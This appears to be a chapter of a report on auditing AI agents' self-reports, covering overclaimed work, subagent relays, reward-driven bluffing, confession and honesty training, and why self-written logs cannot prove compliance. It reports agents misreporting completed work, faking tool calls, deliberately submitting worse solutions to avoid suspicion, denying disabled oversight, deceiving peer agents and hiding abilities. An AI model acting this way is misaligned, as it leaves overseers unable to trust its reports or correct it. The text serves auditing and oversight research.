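Agents also make claims about how their own software works, which they may be unable to observe. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they ran for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about each user, observations of the user's habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. When a new observation resembled an old one, the software was supposed to strengthen the old entry.

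The store of facts worked, but the other two layers never strengthened an entry in 586 writes. The software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, but the Japanese text had none, so it discarded 73.6% of its observations about users. The colleagues still gave a middling rating to the statement that Lita understood their interests. They were more sceptical that Lita was changing through its conversations, and only one of the nine agreed.

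Ikeda and Ishikawa reach three verdicts, much like those for an auditable claim: supported, contradicted and unresolved. The records support Lita's claim to remember past conversations. They contradict the idea that the process designed to build up its knowledge ran, but leave unresolved whether Lita understood its users in some other way. The test was small, and the statements that users rated were the first author's edited summary of Lita's own account, prepared with another model. Still, the write logs and source code revealed a fault that neither Lita's descriptions nor its users' impressions had revealed.

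### When one agent's report is another's input

In a pipeline, an agent's report often goes to another agent. A subagent's report returns to its parent agent as the result of a tool call, just as a file or database row would, and the parent builds on it. If a subagent reads 20 files but reports reading 50, the parent can write "all 50 files reviewed" and nothing in the parent's transcript will contradict the claim. An auditor therefore needs the subagent's transcript as well as the parent's.

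Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task, but the finding comes from the company's own audit.

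A model may also be more likely to accept a claim from a subagent than from another agent. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a fabricated claim when a peer agent sent it in a message, but accepted the same claim when a subagent returned it as a result. The harm increased as the subagent became weaker relative to the agent using it, and nearly disappeared when the two were equally capable. Operators who save money by giving the reading to a cheaper model may therefore increase the risk.

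Agents can mislead one another more deliberately when they have something to gain. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated game in which one agent told another what each target was worth. The first agent gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, and the second, which had no other information, acted on them. In the deception tests of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the receiving agent gave its approval in 40–44% of conversations that contained a false claim and 27% of those that did not. Refusals may explain some of this gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 69% of its deception tasks and a refusal gives the other agent little reason to approve anything. In later self-reports, the deceiving agents acknowledged their false claims in 90% of cases in one setting and 68% in another, so such reports can sometimes expose a deception.

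Errors accumulate when a result depends on several reports. If n reports are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. For five reports that are each right 90% of the time, that is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 50%, if no two reports are ever wrong together, to 90%, if all five are always wrong together.

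Errors in agents' reports are probably not independent, because agents in a pipeline often run the same model, follow similar instructions and read the same documents. In OverclaimBench, the rate of misleading reports varied strongly from task to task, which suggests that some tasks make errors more likely for every agent that attempts them. Tang and colleagues found that problems of all kinds also cluster over time. Sessions had a problem 51.9% of the time when the previous session on the same project had one, compared with 33.6% when it did not.

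If five agents' reports are each wrong in one run out of ten, and their errors are independent, all five will be right in 59% of runs and all wrong in about one run in 100,000. If errors tend to occur together, all five will be right more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If four of the agents repeat what the fifth said, all five will be wrong in one run out of ten, and their reports will look just as consistent. An auditor should therefore count how many agents checked the facts for themselves, which may be far fewer than the number that agree.

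*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face confidently believed a scorer would read the record of their work, although none was reading it. They had found the idea in a document. One agent asserted it, another agreed, and later confirmations repeated it. Other confirmations were genuine, as when one agent reproduced an attack that another had posted. At one point the agents began to sign their messages, which let them verify who had made a claim but not whether it was true.

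## Why agents misreport, and attempts to make them report honestly

An agent that read 20 files but reports reading 50 may have learned in training that confident reports score well. It may also have lost track of what it read, or it may be hiding something. The auditor sees the same false report in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, giving the agent its log helps if it has lost track, but not if it is hiding something. An agent's explanation of why it made a choice may also be wrong because the model may have no reliable access to the computation behind that choice.

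### Training that rewards apparent success

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Training can reward a false answer when the grader can check one kind of answer but not another. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this problem in *Honesty Is a Race*, using a simple task in which a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward r if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns a reward b without any check, even when the function has a bug.

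Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy function, a bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when

pr / b > 1.

One model began with p = 0.735, so the reward for an honest answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a reward ratio above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. In six of the conditions, every run ended that way when the ratio was low enough.

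The condition is stricter early in training, because functions that really are correct also push the model towards answering "correct". The fuller version is

p̃r / b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures that push and p̃ is the acceptance rate on the items where the model still gives both answers. As κ shrinks, runs just above the threshold first drift towards bluffing and then recover. Simply paying more for honesty has a limit. At pr/b = 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A better schedule paid generously at first and then cut the reward. It kept one model at least 67% honest at a ratio where the same model, trained that way from the start, fell to between 4% and 15%.

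These models were small and were judging someone else's code. But if the grader reads only the report, claiming "I reviewed every file" earns the same reward as the bluff.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also provides causal evidence, from a much larger model. The researchers took checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier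 checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The run had no safety training, and the rates shouldn't be applied to the o3 that OpenAI released.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI's change therefore did not end the problem, but without an earlier score on the same test, we can't tell whether it made false claims less common.

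Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for misreporting but test neither. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing claim that the work was finished, in which case better graders would help. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned whether doing the work or reporting it was what mattered. Harder training tasks would help with that.

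### Lost context

A model can use only the text in its context window. When a long run outgrows the window, the harness may cut the early steps or replace them with a summary. The agent then writes its report without the details of those steps, and could make an honest mistake about which files it opened.

Forgetting is probably not the main cause of false claims in OverclaimBench, where the files fitted in the proprietary models' context windows. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material had little to forget, yet they claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This comparison is weaker evidence about a run that missed three files out of 519, where the agent could plausibly have lost count.

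Lost context might also explain why reports drift back towards an abandoned plan, since a summary could keep a short plan but drop the individual steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the drift stayed almost as strong after they accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, so length alone does not explain it. They say they cannot tell from their data whether agents habitually summarise from the plan or have a trained preference for coherent stories. A direct test of the lost-context explanation would have agents write two reports on the same run, one from their remaining context and one with the full log restored.

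### Stated reasons and internal states

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what drove the answer, so an auditor who reads it as an explanation may be misled. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Smyth and colleagues cite, showed this early on. Researchers test the reasoning by changing one thing in the prompt, such as by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, the hint caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

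Højmark and colleagues apply the same idea to beliefs. They changed what the model had learned instead of changing the prompt, partly because capable models recognise a grader's preference in a prompt as a test. On evaluations targeting this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of the transcripts must contain such an action without the reasoning. When a model states a motive in its reasoning, that is good evidence of the motive, but the model may also have motives it doesn't state.

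Other experiments test whether a model can detect its own internal states. One approach tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Another adds the pattern for a concept to the model's internal activity and checks whether the model notices. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues (2024) and Anthropic (2025) as evidence that models have some privileged access to information about themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure.

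None of this means that a model can reliably explain a particular decision. A model may be able to detect an artificial change or describe a general habit, yet be unable to report correctly whether a particular document influenced a sentence. If the auditor of the constructed loan pipeline asked the reader agent whether it had relied on the doctor's letter, the answer would be a guess that the auditor couldn't check.

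A model can also give a false answer while its internal activity still encodes the right one. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, before the training that taught the model to bluff. On one set of logic puzzles, the probe could still recover the right answer after the model had stopped giving it.

### Concealment

An agent conceals something when it gives a false or partial account to keep someone from finding out. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the Hugging Face incident, agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence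 of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied taking malicious actions, such as disabling oversight, when researchers asked about them afterwards.

These cases prove that agents do conceal things, but ordinary overclaiming doesn't require concealment, since the agents in OverclaimBench had nothing to hide. The table lists the results we would expect from each cause if researchers changed the conditions under which an agent writes its report.

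| Cause | Agent gets its full log before reporting | Model learns that graders reward admitted gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for apparent success | False claims may persist | More admissions, unless overclaiming has become a fixed habit |
| Lost context | False claims about actions mostly disappear | Little change in accuracy |
| No access to own computation | Claims about actions improve, claims about reasons do not | Little change in accuracy |
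| Concealment | False claims persist | More admissions only where they serve the agent's purpose |

Smyth and colleagues ran neither experiment. Højmark and colleagues came close to running the second, but they measured broken promises rather than false reports. Existing evidence can still separate some of the causes. A claim to have read an unopened file is about an action, so a lack of access to internal computation can't explain it. It is much harder to tell whether a false report comes from reward for apparent success or from concealment, because a model that has learned to make false claims because they were rewarded may behave just like one that is hiding something.

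### A confession rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the reward for a false report. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. The model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so during training the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

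OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers. An auditor would want the share of violations that went unconfessed, which is

F / M,

where F is the 4.4% and M is the share of answers that broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in half of its answers, it would have left 8.8% of the violations unconfessed. If it did so in a fifth of them, the figure would be 22%.

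One experiment used a deliberately weak grader that could not count words well. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to print "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the grader accepted this. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

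*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing probabilities. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. It is then more likely to be rewarded if it cheats. In its confession, it may again have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie, but it can also show exactly how it cheated, which a grader can easily verify. If the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing honestly. This is essentially the comparison between pr and b in Bottman and Oblomkov's work.

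The argument is weaker for violations that the grader would not find. A grader can easily verify an admission, but verifying a claim that nothing went wrong is about as hard as verifying the original work. If a capable model learns which false denials graders accept, confession training could reward those denials as well. OpenAI's tests provide little evidence about this case, because they gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer but hardly any reason to lie in the confession.

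Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often said so outright, while the untrained version was unsure. But the trained model seemed to confess less fully on a test where it had been told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment and could deliberately score low. In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but omitted its motive, which is what an investigator would most need to know.

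They also gave confessions to a monitor trying to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many of these tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the model's ordinary reasoning, but confessions helped in some. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer people's questions honestly and still reveal nothing about problems they did not think to ask about. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

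### Fine-tuning on admitted mistakes

Li and colleagues use a simpler method. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for 770 training examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. GPT-4.1 learns from these examples both to make mistakes and to admit them.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective secret. The untrained model denied having one every time. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time (F1 of 0.98) and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

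An auditor should read these admissions narrowly, because they described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. The hidden objective was also written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. Li and colleagues expect self-reporting to work less well for objectives learned in training, which a model may pursue without being able to describe. Fine-tuning did not make the model less likely to carry out the hidden task. It also made the model less likely to obey system instructions when user instructions conflicted with them, which it did 61% of the time, down from 72%.

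In one variation, Li and colleagues used questions that the model consistently got wrong. When they trained it to label its answers true or false according to the facts, the honesty mostly did not carry over to hidden objectives, but much of the effect returned when the labels followed the model's own beliefs. The training thus seems to teach a model to report what it believes, so it would not stop the model from reporting a sincere error.

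Training a model to report honestly also risks changing how it does its work. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model generates its output, so training the adapter cannot alter that output. Li and colleagues tried something similar by having the fine-tuned model answer questions about runs by the original GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives nearly as well but recovered fewer details, and a planted cover story now misled it in every task.

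### Reports that cite the log

An operator can require the model to cite a log entry for each claim instead of training it to be honest. A program then checks that the entry exists and records the right kind of action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions show why this would help. Without citations, simple rules that matched file names and commands could settle only 45.2% of the claims. A language model had to judge most of the others, and it was often wrong.

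They recommend treating claims about outcomes, which made up 32% of the total, separately. A claim like "I edited the handler" is easy to link to an edit, but "All tests pass" must be linked to the action that verified it, which may not exist. A citation rule would have exposed false claims in two sessions. In one, the agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log ended with a status check. In the other, it reported creating a request to merge code but had only inspected earlier results.

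They did not test such a rule, and an agent could still cite a real entry that does not support the claim. Statements that something did not happen, such as "I did not modify the settings", have no entry to cite and can be checked only if the log is complete. Citations also do not prevent omissions. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the final report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, its average F1 was 0.202, and a report with correct citations could leave out just as much.

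### Structured records of reasoning

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose having the agent record its reasons at each step, in fixed fields, instead of explaining itself at the end. For step k the record is

Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ),

where I is the intent behind the action, O is what the agent concluded from the result, N is how that changed its strategy, and P is the version of the plan it was following. Their example is an agent at Oracle that investigates a database failure. It finds that one server has stopped accepting connections, abandons its first plan, and traces the fault to a lack of memory. The final record adds a verdict, a confidence score and the evidence for it.

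An operator might not be able to tell from the log alone why the agent checked that server. The agent could have been working through every layer of the system in order or have recognised an error code, and it would have made the same tool call either way. With fixed fields, an operator can also compare thousands of runs and check, for example, how often human experts reject the agent's low-confidence verdicts.

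The agent fills in these fields itself, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may invent a tidy explanation afterwards or produce plausible but empty text. They therefore add three programs that separately record tool requests, shell commands and file changes in a place the agent can read but not modify. After the run, another program compares these records with the agent's and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In their own deployment, such a comparison can catch an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn, but it cannot verify the agent's stated reasons. They describe their evaluation as preliminary and give no figures for how often the fields were accurate.

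### How much weight a self-report deserves

Self-reports are useful even though they are unreliable. Collecting one takes almost no time, while reading a full log can take hours. Investigators can use an admission to decide where to look, and checking one admitted fault is far easier than searching a whole run for unknown ones. For some questions, such as why the agent chose a particular server, the self-report may be the only account.

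Vispute and Kadam also point out that medicine and law rely on case notes and written opinions by the people who made the decisions. A judge's written reasons may not describe what really persuaded the judge, but they commit the court to an argument that a higher court can examine. An agent's stated reasons could be used in the same way. If a lending agent gives a bad reason for refusing a loan, the lender can overturn the refusal without knowing whether that reason was the real cause.

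But an investigator can usually compare a doctor's note with laboratory results, pharmacy records and the patient's own account, and can question the doctor. In an agent pipeline, the harness that stores an agent's report may also have written all the other records. The comparison with medicine therefore supports relying on agents' notes mainly where similar outside records exist.

A sincere error does the most harm when the investigator relies on the report to decide where to look. The agent that confused Montreal with Ashburn had no doubt to express, so nothing in its account would have prompted anyone to check the region. An agent with something to hide can report accurately on almost everything else. Suppose it makes 200 tool calls, records 199 of them correctly and leaves out the one that sent a customer's file to an outsider. A reviewer who checks ten calls from that record will find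 no discrepancy. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to choose at least some of the checks from a list that the agent did not write.

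## What no self-written record can prove

An agent that leaves one call out of its record can pass any check that starts from that record. Zhao proves more generally that a record the audited party writes about its own actions cannot show that every action complied with a policy, however carefully an auditor reads it. The proof assumes a simple model of who writes which records, so how far it applies to a real pipeline depends on how well the model fits that pipeline.

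### Two histories with the same records

In the model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway under another team's control, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their entries. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder is assumed to have given it.

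A history is everything that happened in the period, including the records it left. The auditor applies a decision rule to some of those records to reach a verdict. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose the claim is true in history h₁ and false in history h₂, but the rule reads the same records in both. If R(h) stands for those records and D for the rule, then

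R(h₁) = R(h₂), so D(R(h₁)) = D(R(h₂)).

The rule must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in h₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in h₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable", a result called the same-records lemma.

In Zhao's example, an agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid grant. In another history, it also sends c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of its log. The log lists only a and b in both histories, so a method that reads only the log can't tell them apart. The lemma is almost trivial, but it rules out the common hope that a better auditor or a more capable model could find the problem by studying the log harder.

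### Coverage, approval and signatures

Three results follow from the lemma. The result on coverage applies when the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, which is the case whenever the auditor has only the audited party's own records. For any history in which the coverage claim is true, there is another in which the agent took one more forbidden action and the audited party left it out of the records. The claim is false in the second history but the records are the same, so no sound rule can return "supported" from those records.

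The same argument rules out confirmations that only the agent's side logged. An independent record of an approval can also fall short. Suppose the authorization server recorded that a user approved "send email" but didn't record the recipient. If the user had approved a message to the firm's lawyer, the entry would look the same whether the agent sent it to the lawyer or to a newspaper. If the policy requires approval of the recipient, the independent record has to name the approved recipient.

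The integrity result concerns signed logs, which vendors often offer as audit trails. A signature, or a hash chain that links each entry to the one before it, can expose a change to an existing entry. But an action that was never recorded leaves no entry to check, so the log still verifies. An outside party that holds a fingerprint of the log cannot detect the omission either, because the fingerprint covers only the entries that the audited party submitted.

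### Why one exception is enough

Let A be the set of all actions that the claim covers. The claim states that

for every a in A, a complies with the policy.

An auditor can contradict the claim that all of an agent's actions complied by finding one that did not. To support the claim, the auditor must know that every recorded action complied and that the agent took no unrecorded actions.

Zhao also proves that, when a policy requires a grant for each action, one exception is enough to disprove the claim that the policy was followed. If the records show an action in scope and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that could have left those records. Email tx-23 was such an exception.

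A self-written log can therefore incriminate its writer even though it can't clear them, so an auditor should still read the operator's log. In the model, the audited party never invents actions, so an entry that shows a forbidden action amounts to an admission.

These results give only necessary conditions. A gateway log does not support a claim about all outgoing email if the agent can send email that bypasses the gateway.

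### When the model's assumptions fail

Real agents sometimes invent actions. METR found faked tool calls in the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. If the audited party can invent entries, more histories fit the same records, which can make more claims undecidable but never fewer. So the three negative results still hold, but claims become harder to contradict. For tx-23, the gateway showed that an email left the agent's account, and the agent's own entry showed that the agent had sent it. If that entry could be false, a person might have sent the email from the same account.

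Errors by the independent writers are more serious, because they can make either verdict wrong. If a gateway stops logging during an outage, it could miss a forbidden message, and the auditor would wrongly return "supported". An authorization server that loses a grant could make a permitted action look like a violation. The assumption about approvals fails if someone else uses the account, or if the agent can approve its own requests with the user's credentials.

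The demand for a rule that is never wrong is also stricter than ordinary auditing. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality, the practice of ignoring errors too small to matter. An auditor willing to accept some risk of error can learn something from a self-written log. Let p be the probability, before anyone reads the log, that the agent broke the policy, and let q be the probability that the log would hide every violation if there were any. After a clean log, the probability of a violation is

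pq / (pq + 1 − p).

If an auditor starts with a 10% estimate that a violation occurred, and the log shows none, the new estimate depends on how likely the log was to show a violation. If the log would certainly fail to show one, the estimate stays at 10%. If it would fail only one time in five, the estimate falls to about 2%. The log contains no evidence about this failure rate, so the auditor has to estimate it from tests of the harness or from experience with the operator.

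### One missing field

A log can also list every action and still omit a detail that the policy depends on. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if every relevant entry lacks a field the policy requires. This follows from the same-records lemma. For example, if a policy forbids sending customer data outside the company and the log omits recipients, the log looks the same whether the emails went to colleagues or to outsiders.

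Having every required field somewhere in the log is not enough either. If the approval field survives for only one email, the log meets Nian and colleagues' condition but doesn't show whether anyone approved the others.

Their definition can also be too strict. Suppose a policy requires that an email's recipient be a customer and that a person have approved the email. If the log shows that the recipient was not a customer, the email broke the policy whether or not anyone approved it. Under the definition, the case would still be "undecidable" if the approval field were missing everywhere. Under the same-records lemma, the log is enough to establish the violation, because no compliant history could have produced it.

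An investigator can sometimes fill a gap later, for example by inferring from a text's style which agent wrote it. But Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace in the surviving records. Before choosing a log format, an operator therefore has to decide which policies it wants to be able to check.

### Overstated and understated abilities

Auditors also have to assess claims about what an agent can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) studies an agent that chooses its self-reports strategically and finds that testing can show that the agent has overstated its abilities, but not that it has understated them.

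If an agent falsely claims that it can tell inputs s₁ and s₂ apart, an evaluator who can distinguish them can refute the claim. The evaluator sends each input and accepts only a reply that looks, to the evaluator, the same as that input. Because the agent perceives the two inputs as identical, it must reply to both in the same way. No single reply can match both, so the agent fails at least once.

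Now suppose the agent can distinguish the inputs but claims that it can't. It can ignore the difference and behave exactly like a weaker agent, and then no test of their behaviour can tell the two apart.

Mahran illustrates this with solutions to mathematical problems, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. An agent that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it gets one of them wrong. Another agent can recognise flawed reasoning but always replies as if it were valid. Even an evaluator who checks the reasoning can't distinguish this agent from one that reads only the final answers.

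The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's reply depends only on what it perceives of the current input, with no memory of earlier tests.
- The evaluator can distinguish the two inputs and tests both of them.
- The same input always gets the same reply. If the agent replies at random, it can pass both tests by luck with a probability of at most 1/4, or 4⁻ᵐ if the evaluator tests each input m times. Five repetitions bring this below 0.1%.
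- An agent that understates its ability knows how the weaker agent would behave and can copy it exactly.

Exact imitation is the most demanding of these, and a real model that attempts it may be detected. Mahran proves that an exact imitation exists, but not that a model could find it or carry it out. The result also concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. An agent could pass this test by copying back whatever it receives, so refuting a claim such as "I can detect forged payslips" requires testing the agent on that task.

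Changing the model can sometimes expose a hidden ability. Mahran cites Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of language models. In models instructed to underperform, the noise significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. A model with altered weights is a different agent, so this does not contradict the result.

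An honest agent can also understate its limits. For example, it can't report that it confuses two inputs if it has always perceived them as the same.

### Cheap talk

Economists have studied how much a listener should believe a speaker who has an interest in what the listener concludes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes. In games of cheap talk, nobody can verify what the speaker says and lying carries no penalty, while in games of verifiable disclosure, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. An agent's final report is close to cheap talk if no one will compare it with a log.

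Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker of this kind reveals only a range that contains the truth in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still stands.

For a small example, suppose an agent has read some share of a set of files, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. It wants the user to believe that the share is 0.1 higher than it is, and the user knows this. Suppose the agent reports "a little" when the share is below x and "a lot" when it is above. The user's best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, x/2 and (1 + x)/2. An agent whose share is exactly x must be indifferent between the two reports, so the estimate it wants must lie halfway between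 those midpoints:

x + 0.1 = (2x + 1) / 4, which gives x = 0.3.

"A lot" therefore means anything above 30%, and the user should estimate 65%. With this bias, no more detailed set of reports is credible. If the agent reports "92%", the user should treat it as "a lot", because an agent that had read only 82% would also report "92%" if the user believed the figure. If the agent wanted the user to overestimate by 25 percentage points or more, its report would carry no information.

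In the extreme cases described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one with exactly opposed interests conveys nothing useful. Whether an agent's report is worth reading therefore depends on what its training rewarded, which the user usually doesn't know. The theory also assumes that both sides reason strategically, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has merely lost part of its context.

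### Unravelling

Verifiable disclosure can lead to the opposite result. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom notes that Grossman had already made essentially the same argument, which economists now call unravelling.

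Suppose five vendors have verified safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a lender pays more for a higher expected score. If all five stayed silent, the lender would assume the average, 60. The vendors with 80 and 100 would gain by publishing their scores. The average of the silent vendors would then be 40, so the vendor with 60 would publish too. That would leave an average of 30, and the vendor with 40 would publish. Only the vendor with 20 would have no reason to publish, and the lender could infer its score from its silence.

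This breaks down if the lender doesn't know whether a vendor has a score. Add five vendors that never took the test and whose expected score is 60. The vendors with 20 and 40 can now hide among them. The seven silent vendors have an average of

(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7 ≈ 51,

which is more than either of the two would get by publishing. The vendor with 60 still publishes, so the unravelling stops there.

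Milgrom concedes that the buyer in the model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An auditor with only a self-written log can't verify that statement. Zhao's audited party, like Milgrom's salesman, may omit information but not invent it, yet the argument for full disclosure applies to it only if some other record would reveal an omission.

### When silence is evidence

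An operator's silence is strong evidence when the auditor knows that the operator has the record, could hand it over with little effort or risk, and knows that the auditor will draw a conclusion from a refusal. An operator that has a complete March log and declines to show it is in roughly the same position as the silent vendor with a score of 20. Confidentiality can be a genuine reason to refuse, but it is a weak one if the operator could show the log to an auditor bound to secrecy.

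A lost log is weaker evidence because honest operators lose logs too. Suppose 1% of operators broke a policy, and 20% of the violators are missing a month's log, compared with 2% of the others. A missing log then raises the probability of a violation from 1% to about 9%, which is a good reason to investigate but not to report a violation.

Zhao leaves open whether silence should ever count as a violation, but a contract can settle in advance what happens when a required log is missing. It could let the customer withhold payment or end the contract without claiming that the vendor broke any other rule. The vendor would then bear the loss when no one can establish what happened, which seems fair because it controls how well it keeps its logs.

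Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only a few of the available facts. In equilibrium, the salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. An auditor who accepts ten session logs that the operator chose should likewise assume that the other logs are no better than the worst of the ten. The auditor would do better to choose the ten at random.

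An auditor usually can't infer much from an action's absence from an agent's report, because reports on long coding sessions mention only about one action in eleven. Asking the agent to list every file it sent outside the company is more useful, because an incomplete list would be a false statement that the auditor can test against other records.

### The log of 400 messages

In the constructed loan pipeline, the auditor could not tell whether 12 labelled summaries broke the lender's policy D-3, because no record linked each value to its source. Suppose the lender later finds working files that trace every value in those summaries to a payslip, a bank statement or an employer's letter, so the 12 summaries now pass. The coordinator's log lists 400 messages to the vendor in March, one for each application, and all 400 comply with D-3.

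Two different histories could have produced this log of 400 compliant messages. In one, the coordinator sent those messages and nothing else. In the other, it also opened one of the 18 medical notes that the reader had not opened and sent it to the vendor in a 401st message, which its harness failed to log. The lender's claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so the auditor must return "undecidable" on this log alone.

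The match between 400 applications and 400 messages does not show that the log is complete, because an unlogged message would not change the count. Signing the log would not help the lender either. The claim also covers files that the scorer opened in the document store, which would not appear among the coordinator's outgoing messages. If even one logged message had contained a page of a medical note, the auditor could have returned "contradicted" from the same log.

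## Tamper-evident logs and independent records

To find out whether the constructed loan pipeline sent a 401st message, the auditor needs a record that the coordinator's harness did not write, and some assurance that nobody has changed it since. Engineers have had good ways to detect such changes for decades, but independent records are much rarer. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

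### Hash chains

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that have the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers one log entry and the previous fingerprint. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

starting from a fixed value h₀. The last fingerprint, called the head, depends on every entry and on their order. If someone changes entry 20 in a log of 400, the entry no longer matches h₂₀. Correcting h₂₀ makes h₂₁ wrong, and so on up to the head.

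But whoever changed the entry can recalculate all 381 fingerprints in a fraction of a second. The chain then passes verification again, and the only trace is a different head. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new head with a copy of the old one that the log's owner could not reach.

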